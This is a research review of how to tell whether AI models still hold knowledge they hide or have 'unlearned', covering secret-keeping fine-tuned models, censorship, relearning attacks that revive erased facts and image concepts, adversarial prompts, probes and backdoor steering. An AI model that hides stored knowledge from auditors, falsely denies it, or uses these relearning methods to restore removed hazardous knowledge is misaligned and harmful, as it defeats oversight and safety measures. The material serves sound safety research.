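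To check that the models had learned their secret words, the researchers asked each one to think of any word and give a hint for it. Each model's hints consistently pointed to its secret word. The original Gemma hardly ever hinted at "gold", one of the secret words.

A smaller model then acted as an auditor and had one guess at the word. In some trials it saw only the conversation, while in others it also saw evidence from inside the secret-keeping model, such as the words closest to its activations in a middle layer. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

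| What the auditor received | User asks for a hint | User demands the word |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 42.1 | 1.1 |
| Words closest to the activations | 85.1 | 2.8 |
| Next words predicted from a middle layer | 84.0 | 4.1 |
| Descriptions from a feature dictionary | 62.4 | 1.4 |
| Best technique without access to internals | – | 7.2 |

The auditor guessed the word from the hints alone 42% of the time, using its own knowledge, such as what alchemists wanted to make. Evidence from inside the model doubled the auditor's success rate. The same kind of evidence from the original Gemma reduced the auditor's success to between 9 and 30%, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning.

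When a user demanded the word, the model usually refused, and the internal evidence was almost useless. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse without computing the word but needs it to write a good hint. The other techniques also failed, partly because the training had strongly suppressed the English word. Some of them worked better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, so part of the suppression applied to the name rather than the concept.

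Other secrets were much easier to extract. The researchers trained another version of Gemma to answer as if every user were a woman, or every user were a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When users asked about their gender directly, an auditor who saw only the conversation guessed correctly about 50% of the time, which is chance. Evidence from inside the model raised this to as much as 87%. Having the model continue text that the researchers had started raised it to between 95 and 98%.

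Results from models with artificial secrets may not apply to models that developers have censored. In an earlier version of the study, the fine-tuning data contained almost nothing except the secret, which made methods that use the model's internals look unrealistically effective. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat. The techniques also don't transfer reliably. The most successful one for the gender secret was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, but when Casademunt and colleagues tried this on Qwen3‑32B, the honesty score fell from 43 to 38.

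### Refusal, false denial and ignorance

A model may fail to give a fact because it refuses, because it gives a false answer instead of the one it has stored, or because it never learned the fact. A refusal is the easiest to recognise, but it is little evidence of whether the model knows the fact, since a model can also refuse questions it couldn't have answered. If refusal is the only obstacle, disabling the refusal mechanism should make the correct details appear.

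A model that falsely denies something it knows should give the correct answer when the framing changes, and should be able to recognise the denial as false. The Qwen3 models did both. This helps to rule out another explanation, that the models had learned the official account as fact. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that state-controlled media appear in training data and can make a model's answers more favourable to the government. A model that had learned only the official account should repeat it in every framing and judge it accurate. The models may still have learned only the official account of some of the facts that no technique recovered.

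If a model doesn't know a fact, its answers should stay wrong or vague however the question is framed, or vary between attempts as guesses do. By this standard, DeepSeek‑R1 knew most of the facts it left out. Over ten ordinary answers to each question, it neither mentioned nor contradicted 49% of the reference facts. After it saw truthful examples on other subjects, that figure fell to 4%. GPT‑4.1 mini, the source of the facts, left out 1.4% itself, so some of the remaining gaps may be ordinary omissions.

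Users can't run such comparisons on every answer, and censorship may be harder to notice in newer models. Yang and colleagues compared four generations of Alibaba's image-reading models. The share of answers that followed the official account rose from 5% to 33%, while refusals fell from 9% to 5%. The four models differ in size and design, so a change in censorship training may not be the only cause. A keyword search that caught 73% of refusals caught only 5% of the answers that followed the official account.

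Looking inside a model can help show that it knows something, but finding nothing there doesn't prove ignorance. The secret-word model's activations often revealed the word while the model was writing a hint, but hardly ever while it was refusing. A test of whether a model lacks a fact should therefore include tasks that require that fact but don't ask the model to state it.

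## Forgotten knowledge that returns after a little training

Training an unlearned model a little more can also show what knowledge remains in it. Suppose a model has apparently forgotten 100 people's birthdays. If training it on ten of them makes it recite the other 90, those 90 must still have been in the weights, because one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's.

This reasoning fails if the new examples could have taught the model what is being tested. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reports results for small image classifiers that had learned to read handwritten digits and then unlearned the digit 3 by one of five methods. Refitting only the last layer on all ten digits raised their accuracy on 3s to between 96.8% and 98.5%, but classifiers retrained from scratch without any 3s reached 95.3% after the same refit. A network that has learned the other nine digits apparently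 needs very little training to recognize a 3, so the high accuracy after refitting does not prove that knowledge of 3s survived the unlearning.

The fair measure is therefore how much more the unlearned model recovers than a never-trained model given the same extra training. For the digits, this excess was at most about 3 points. A different test separated the unlearned classifiers from the retrained ones much better. When a single linear map translated each network's internal features into those of the original network, accuracy on 3s was 84 to 97% for the unlearned classifiers and 59% for the retrained ones.

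### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test around facts that are no help in guessing one another. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A method has removed the answer, 1948, if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the answer been 1949. If θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U(θ) for the weights afterwards and Y for the true answer, the condition is

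I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger look for signs of it. After a model has unlearned a set of facts, they retrain it on 628 of them and test it on 157 others. Their main measure is

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

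They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, another trained the model on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, scrambled the activations that forget-set text produces. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of 20th-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. The test was multiple choice, so lucky guesses inflate that figure a little. The dates still came back after a stronger version of RMU that lowered accuracy on other subjects to 25%.

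The result was different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it got at most 31.2% right. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, that score would equal a recovery rate of about 32%. The two methods therefore seem to have left almost no knowledge of the birthdays that retraining could recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, so benchmarks that use invented facts, such as *TOFU*, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for real facts.

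The researchers also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining the model on some of these birthdays raised its accuracy on the others to 83%. A failed recovery would be harder to interpret, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, revealing some facts might not reveal the rest.

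### Text that leaves out the answer

A few months earlier, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had asked whether loosely related text could revive forgotten material. They trained Llama 2 7B further on Harry Potter text, then used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make the model unlearn it. Next, they trained the model briefly on passages that didn't contain "Hermione" or "Granger". The unlearned model had answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After the brief training, it answered "Hermione Granger", a name the passages couldn't have supplied.

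Another model recovered the titles of books by invented authors, though those titles were missing from its relearning text. In both experiments, the missing name or title came back more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning. With the invented authors, the success rate fell after about 40 relearning steps.

Training on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione also helped a model continue passages it had memorised from the fifth Harry Potter book and then unlearned, although the facts contained no text from those passages. The test used only 15 passages. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, training on public articles about related subjects restored much of the answer quality lost through unlearning.

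A smaller experiment suggests how this works. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on only the beginnings of the lists, up to and including "Anthony". The table shows how often the model produced "Anthony Mark" after this retraining.

| Relearning steps | Pair occurred once in the original training | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
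|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made both names improbable but had only weakened the link between them, so when "Anthony" became probable again, "Mark" did too. This effect was stronger if the pair had been common in training. Training on lists of women's names restored the pair 20% of the time, and training on gibberish restored it 9% of the time, so even meaningless text weakened the suppression slightly.

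### The form of the sentence

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, find that similar sentence structure matters more for relearning than a shared subject. Hu and colleagues had concluded that relearning works better when the text is related to the forgotten material. A benchmark that had supported their conclusion used relearning sets of different sizes, so some models received more training steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the steps and used each model's best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

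In their main experiment, a model unlearned ten of *TOFU*'s invented authors and then had to give an author's full name from a place and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, while the second contained questions about different authors' full names, worded almost identically to the test. The second set restored many more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none.

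This is surprising because the first set contains the forgotten names. One answer says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is most of what the model needs to answer the test question. The reversal curse may be part of the reason, since learning a person's birthplace from their name doesn't necessarily help a model recall the name from the birthplace. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of related text that presents facts in the direction the test requires, from description to name.

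Yoon and colleagues' explanation resembles the case of Anthony and Mark. The answers all begin with something like "The full name of the author is". Unlearning mainly made this opening unlikely and did less to suppress the name that followed. Training on other authors restored the opening, and the forgotten name came back with it.

Their remedy is to paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that the model can't lower its score just by avoiding one phrase. After 50 unlearning steps on the varied questions, the names no longer returned. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, and its average score on the retain set rose from 0.16 to 0.31. However, the relearning questions still had the old form, which the varied forget set didn't resemble. Relearning on equally varied questions would be a harder test.

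### Unlearning methods that resist relearning

Some newer methods target this weakness. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test to evaluate MCU, an addition to existing methods that acts on the minor components of a model's internal representations. The paper compares models that had forgotten the same amount before retraining, which matters because a model that forgot less has less to regain. On both datasets, models regained fewer of the held-out facts with MCU than without it.

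*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a reference model trained without the forget set in each comparison. The paper's method, FRP, allowed the least recovery of any unlearning method tested when the relearning data mixed forget-set and retain-set examples, but did so less consistently when the data came from only one of the two sets. Training on indirect substitutes for the forget set recovered little, so Hu and colleagues' results with loosely related text may not hold for every method and training setup.

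Resistance can also wear off quickly. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a hardened version of the reasoning model QwQ gave deceptive answers only about 4% of the time after relearning from ten examples, but more than 80% of the time after 25. Hardening had delayed the return by a few examples. But deception is a behaviour, and 25 examples might be enough to teach it to a model that had never shown it, so the result is weak evidence of what remained in the weights.

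The same doubt applies when the relearning data is the forget set itself, because such training can teach the facts a second time. *BLADE* (2026) reports a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.83 for the next best. The method's performance still dropped when its developers trained the model on the forget set again.

A model can also resist relearning because it no longer works properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) briefly retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous knowledge. Two that still worked normally on other subjects regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Those whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so a researcher who tested only the forgotten subject might have ranked them as the most secure.

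### Erased celebrities and other pictures

Image generators regain erased concepts in much the same way. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. In a separate experiment, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which software recognised an erased target.

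| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |

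The celebrity results are close to an independent-fact test, because nobody can work out one actor's face from another's. EraseDiff's rise from 0% to 69% must therefore come almost entirely from faces still stored in the model. Fine-tuning also caused some models to draw an erased object, such as a car, when asked for one they were supposed to keep, such as an airplane.

UCE hardly changed, which Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute to its direct edit of the cross-attention matrices. Yet in the tests with partial pictures, UCE's model was the most likely to finish an erased object that the original model had started. The knowledge was still in the model, and fine-tuning on other people's faces probably did little to undo an edit tied to particular names. Surviving unrelated fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that an erasure method removed the knowledge.

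The researchers also analyse a simplified linear model and conclude that some return is inevitable whenever the new training overlaps with the erased concept. In this model, a matrix *W* estimates the noise ε in a noisy picture *x*_t = √α *x* + √(1−α) ε, and training minimises the average of ‖*Wx*_t − ε‖². Let *P* project onto the directions that represent the erased concept. Successful erasure means *PW* = 0, and the gradient in those directions is then

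*P*∇ = −2√(1−α) *P*

Fine-tuning does change the weights in the directions affected by erasure, but the formula for that change doesn't include the fine-tuning pictures, so the change doesn't depend on whether they overlap with the erased concept. The erased model has stopped estimating noise in those directions, and any further training teaches it to start again. If the new pictures contain nothing in those directions, the model eventually learns to treat everything there as noise and remove it, so the concept doesn't return. The analysis therefore doesn't establish that the concept returns when the weights change.

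### Short-term and long-term forgetting

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to restore ten kinds of object that had been erased with ESD or UCE. One of their two techniques reversed ESD's training, steering the model towards the target's name instead of away from it. This raised average recognition from 0.5% to 76.7% in models erased with ESD, slightly above the original model's 74.9%, and from 11.2% to 48.8% in models erased with UCE. Because the technique needs no pictures of the target, the recovery could be strong evidence that the erased model still stored the objects, but only if that model supplied the noise estimates. The published formula doesn't specify whether the erased model or the original supplied them, and the original could have taught the erased model what the objects look like.

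Their other technique, DreamBooth, trains on a few pictures of the target. It raised recognition to 47.0% after ESD and 58.3% after UCE. Developers use DreamBooth to add subjects that weren't in a generator's training data, such as a customer's dog, so some of this gain may be new learning. The results for artistic styles make that likely. After DreamBooth, one model's pictures scored 0.97 for similarity to Caravaggio's style, compared with 0.23 for the original model's, so recovered knowledge can't explain the whole increase.

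Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, also train on a few pictures of the target, but use the speed of its return to distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In short-term forgetting, the picture knowledge survives and the model has lost only the way to it, so a little training restores it. In long-term forgetting, the erasure has replaced the knowledge or moved it elsewhere. They measure

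recovery score = (accuracy after relearning − accuracy after erasure) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after erasure)

ESD scored 81% for parachutes, 72% for churches and 49% for garbage trucks. AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts designed to revive the target, scored 4%, 18% and 8%, and SHS scored 0%, 2% and 0%.

SHS seems to have achieved the deepest forgetting, but almost all its erased targets returned in Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments. Damage to the model may explain the difference, just as a language model can resist relearning because it has collapsed. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose settings in which the models still worked well, whereas in Polowczyk and colleagues' study, an SHS model erased to prevent nudity scored 129 on a standard measure of distance from real pictures, compared with 17 for the original model.

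AdvUnlearn's model scored 19 on the same measure, so it wasn't broken. However, AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, while the relearning trained only the noise predictor. The noise predictor might still have contained all its information about churches while the encoder kept sending it the wrong signals. If so, the recovery score was low because the researchers trained the wrong component, and it isn't evidence that the knowledge was gone.

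The study had no comparison model that had never seen the targets, but one experiment partly makes up for this. After erasing nudity from a model, the researchers retrained it on nude pictures of one sex only, and it regained the concept for the other sex too.

Ordinary users could reverse an erasure without meaning to. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then taught each erased model a particular dog from four photographs. In the model erased with ESD, the share of prompts that produced a gun rose from 2% to 24%. Their own method, SHACE, erases a concept without changing the 30 attention heads (parallel units in the attention layers) that normally change least in fine-tuning. With SHACE, the share rose only from 0% to 6%, compared with 0% to 34% when erasure could change every head.

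Which heads stay fixed seems to matter less than the researchers suggest. The rate rose from 2% to 4% when 30 randomly chosen heads stayed fixed, and from 0% to 4% when the 30 least stable heads did. SHACE's choice of heads helped more clearly against adversarial prompts, which a search program optimises to revive the target, but most of that benefit was present before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE offers no guarantee against someone who trains directly on the target.

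### Relearning and indirect prompts

Relearning and indirect prompts can both recover suppressed knowledge through material close to it. Wang and colleagues found that prompts describing an erased object's surroundings lie near prompts that name it in the text encoder's space. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, the most effective relearning sets produced activations and weight updates similar to those the forgotten text itself would produce. The type of similarity may differ between the two cases, though. The word "jockey" suggests a horse because of its meaning, while a question about one author revived another author's name because of its phrasing.

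An indirect prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the request. It can succeed only if some connection between related knowledge and the suppressed knowledge has survived. Relearning can repair a broken connection, after which naming the target may retrieve the knowledge again for every user. But relearning requires access to the weights or to a service that fine-tunes the model, so a company that offers neither has more reason to worry about prompts than about relearning.

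A model that resists indirect prompts may still regain suppressed knowledge after a little training. The unlearned model withstood the indirect question about house-elves, but relearning restored its knowledge of Hermione. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that automated prompt search gets little useful signal from models whose activations have been scrambled, but that a small amount of fine-tuning restored their hazardous knowledge. In Li and colleagues' study, a method called Co-Erasing let through 10% of adversarial prompts before fine-tuning and between 38% and 48% after three kinds of fine-tuning.

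Conversely, some methods seem to resist relearning but still respond to indirect prompts. AdvUnlearn resisted relearning well, yet in Wang and colleagues' tests its model still drew dogs from indirect prompts about three quarters as often as the original did. ResAlign, a method designed to survive fine-tuning, let through 36% of adversarial prompts before fine-tuning and 34 to 56% afterwards. SHACE did fairly well both before and after, letting through 10% and then 16 to 22%. But adversarial prompts are found by search, and a method that blocks them may still respond to a description such as "a jockey at a racetrack".

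These comparisons mostly combine different studies, targets and versions of each method. A cleaner experiment would erase horses with the same thirteen methods as Wang and colleagues, fine-tune each edited model on pictures without horses, and test it with the same direct and indirect prompts before and after fine-tuning. It would also fine-tune and test a generator trained without horses in the same way.

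## Looking for the suppressed concept inside the network

Relearning tests leave some doubt, because further training can teach a concept again rather than uncover it. Reading the concept directly from the weights would remove that doubt. Nobody can do this fully for a large model, but it is possible for very small networks trained on logical rules. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used such networks to find out what unlearning does to stored knowledge.

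### Clauses that are visible in the weights

Each network takes a list of variables that are on or off and answers yes or no. A typical formula divides 16 variables into four clauses of four, and the right answer is yes when every variable in at least one clause is on. One of the clauses is

x₆ and x₁₀ and x₁₁ and x₁₅

Each clause stands for one concept in a large model, so the researchers can erase one and check whether the others survive.

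The networks have two layers. After training, some neurons in the first layer have large positive weights on the variables of a particular clause. An idealised neuron for the clause above would compute

max(0, x₆ + x₁₀ + x₁₁ + x₁₅ − 3)

which equals 1 when all four variables are on and 0 otherwise. The second layer turns this signal into a yes. In practice one neuron may serve several clauses, so parts of two clauses can activate it when neither is complete. Other neurons, which the researchers call negative, detect these false alarms and cancel them. A plot of the first-layer weights shows which neurons encode which clause.

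Kodama and colleagues made the networks forget one or two target clauses by gradient ascent, the task vector method or distillation. In distillation, a new network with random starting weights learns to imitate the old one on examples that don't involve the target clauses. They chose settings for each method that stopped the network from recognising the target clauses while it still recognised the others.

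All three methods worked, judging by the models' answers, but gradient ascent and the task vector method barely changed the weights. The researchers measured the cosine distance between the weights before and after erasure, which is 0 for identical patterns and about 1 for unrelated ones. It was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and 0.017 after the task vector method. It was about 1 after distillation, but that alone doesn't prove removal, because a new network would probably store even a clause it knew in different neurons.

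### Why an erased clause comes back

The researchers then fine-tuned the edited networks for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the training data. The table gives the median number of epochs before a network again recognised 80% of the target's examples, for formulas whose clauses share no variables.

| Method | Trained on target clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses | Failed to recover from other clauses |
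|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | – | – | 100% |

The distilled networks come close to a network that never learned the target. None of them recovered it from the other clauses, whereas 46% of the gradient ascent networks and 83% of the task vector networks did, so the difference must come from what those edits left behind. The recovery figures count only correct yes answers, so a network that had started answering yes to everything would also score well, but the distilled networks had the same fine-tuning and didn't show this effect.

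One possible explanation is that the edit is so shallow that any small change to the weights, even a random one, can undo it. Another is that the clauses depend on shared parts of the network, so training on the other clauses moves those parts back to their original values and restores the target clause too.

To decide between them, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in the weights that connect each neuron to each clause. Let *d*₀ be the change that would restore the original weights, and *d*_f the change that fine-tuning actually made. They calculated

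parallel fraction = |*d*_f · *d*₀| / (‖*d*_f‖ ‖*d*₀‖)

which is 1 when fine-tuning moved the weights along the same line as the erasure. For clauses of four to eight variables, a random change would average between 0.42 and 0.29. The measured averages were between 0.91 and 1.00 after the task vector method, and between 0.85 and 1.00 for target clauses after gradient ascent. This rules out random drift, and the researchers take it as evidence for shared features.

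But the fraction may be high simply because the variables in a clause all play the same role, so almost any training will raise or lower their weights together. Suppose an erasure lowers four weights by 0.1 each, and later training raises them by 0.08, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.09. The parallel fraction is 0.998, regardless of why the weights rose.

A comparison with a second set of formulas, whose clauses do share variables, better supports the shared-feature explanation. After gradient ascent, practice on other clauses restored the target in a median of 25 epochs with shared variables and 37 without, and the failure rate was 17% rather than 54%. After the task vector method, the median was 6 epochs rather than 14, and every network recovered. But the targets in the second set were also slightly quicker to relearn from their own examples, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. The comparison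 also doesn't rule out the other explanation. Adding random changes of the same size to the erased weights could test it.

### Probes and features

Large models have no such legible code, so researchers more often study their activations. The simplest tool is a linear probe. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in the model, the probe computes

P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

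Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples without changing the model, then test the probe on new examples. Because a probe needs labelled examples, it can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Each approximates the activations *x* as

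*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ(*x*), which is never negative, is how active it is. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

One of these features responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Anthropic adds in its summary that the feature responded to discussions in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and that such features respond to an entity's description as well as its name. Anthropic briefly offered a version of the model with this feature turned up, Golden Gate Claude, which kept bringing conversations round to the bridge.

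The bridge therefore has one internal representation that many different inputs can activate, the kind that ERUF tried to suppress for musicians. But the feature's boundaries are vague. Templeton and colleagues found that it also responded weakly to similar bridges and other monuments, and *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of its activations have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppressing the feature completely could therefore affect much besides the bridge, while suppressing only its strong activations might leave a faint hint of the bridge.

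A dictionary can also miss a concept. The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so a target concept with no feature may still be represented in that part.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the output

Models also encode facts that they don't state, even when nobody has tried to suppress those facts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured this with about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, who wrote a book, who makes a product or which record label a musician is on. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three open models, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them.

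They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score ranks the candidate answers:

*K* = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of producing an answer or of judging it true, or from a probe on the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge when the probe's score gives a clearly higher *K* than every output-based score.

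For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B confused it with a BMW engine also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct candidate higher in three of them, while the probe did so in all eight.

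Across the three models, *K* was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, a model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one.

Luck can hardly explain that 9%. The models had failed on all 1,000 attempts for 56% of the questions, so the probe picked out the correct answer in about a sixth of those cases. A random ranking would do as well only if the model had produced about five different wrong answers per question, which seems too few for questions about spouses and authors. But the probe may have used other clues. The added answer was always a real person or company, while some of the sampled answers may have been made up. Testing the probe on questions whose answers a model can't know, like those in Dingeto's lie-detector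 study, would show how much such clues help.

A probe that detects an answer in an unlearned model therefore doesn't show that unlearning hid it, because the answer may already have been hidden. Comparing the gap before and after unlearning is more informative.

### Concept vectors that survive unlearning

Probes show what a model computes for a given input, but stored knowledge must ultimately be in the weights. Much of a language model's factual knowledge seems to sit in its MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers. Each neuron in an MLP layer has a fixed output vector *v*ᵢ, and the layer adds up these vectors in proportion to the neurons' activations *a*ᵢ:

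layer output = Σ *a*ᵢ *v*ᵢ

Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024), look for vectors that encode a recognisable concept. To see which tokens a vector promotes, they multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. If "Hogwarts", "wizard" and "Dumbledore" scored highest, for instance, the vector would be a good candidate for encoding Harry Potter.

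The researchers collected hundreds of these concept vectors from two open models and checked them after unlearning. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed the vectors and mostly prevented the model from using them. When the researchers damaged the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became harder to trick into revealing it, which showed that the vectors were not just correlated with the knowledge.

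The benchmark can include only concepts for which the search found a clear vector. A concept that a model stores in many places, with no single clear vector, might respond differently to the same treatment.

### Neurons with one job or several

How many concepts have a clear vector depends on how networks divide their work among neurons, which researchers disagree about. For years the leading view was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A single neuron then helps represent many unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Turner, Wu and Batson still held the superposition view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026).

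That October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the classic examples, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3‑32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about another 7% have two related functions. What looks like an arbitrary mixture is usually a concept that branched during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

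The 90% is a rough figure from preliminary audits. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave more formal evidence. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the specialised parts of a newer Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function or one that clearly dominated, though some served unrelated purposes.

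In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. But a neuron with a single output can still serve unrelated facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, so a developer who deleted it to remove knowledge of the program might also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible.

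Even neurons with clear functions don't store one fact each. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented related concepts. Larger models also use more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. To stay within it, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000, although that was a smaller share of its neurons.

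### What this means for cutting a concept out

If superposition is right, a developer can't remove a concept by deleting neurons, because each neuron also carries pieces of unrelated concepts. The developer must first separate the concepts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to split MLP vectors into interpretable features, picks out the features that belong to the target concept, and edits only their directions in the weights.

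If most neurons have one main function, the developer could identify what each neuron does and predict the damage before removing any. But deleting a single neuron might still not remove Mario, because the model might produce him by combining neurons for Nintendo, plumbers, moustaches and Italian names, all of which it needs for other things. The developer would then have to break this combination while leaving its parts usable.

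Erasing a concept should damage mostly related subjects if concepts branch, but unrelated ones as well if they are mixed arbitrarily. Cammarata also found that image networks with less capacity form coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which would make it hard to erase one kind alone. The horse experiments fit branching better than arbitrary mixing, since images of donkeys were damaged much more than images of cactuses, though those edits acted on cross-attention and not on single neurons.

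Both views could be partly right. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects crowding in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons. If that is correct, editing neurons' weights should cause less collateral damage than suppressing a direction in the residual stream.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

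A standard objection to probing is that a probe may decode information the model never uses. With indirect prompts, for example, a probe might detect "horse" in the activations for a prompt about a jockey. The model may represent the horse, or it may represent only the jockey while the probe has learned that jockeys go with horses. In the second case, the probe could detect "horse" even if the model had no concept of a horse.

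To test whether a suspected representation affects the output, researchers have to change the activations or weights and see whether the output changes as expected. They can delete the representation, as Hong and colleagues did, or swap it for another, as in the experiment where replacing Texas with California changed the model's answer to Sacramento. As a control, they make a change of the same size in a random direction, because any large disturbance can alter an answer.

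Probes sometimes fail this test. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt) in 16 models. They pushed the models' activations along a probe direction based on questions Anthropic had used to detect such behaviour. This worked no better than pushing in random directions.

Finding a direction that produces a concept when added to a model does not show that the model uses that direction for the concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. Two other vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one.

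Deletion tests also work poorly on suppressed knowledge, because deleting a stored fact has no observable effect if the model already fails to give the answer. A better test is to undo the suppression without supplying the answer.

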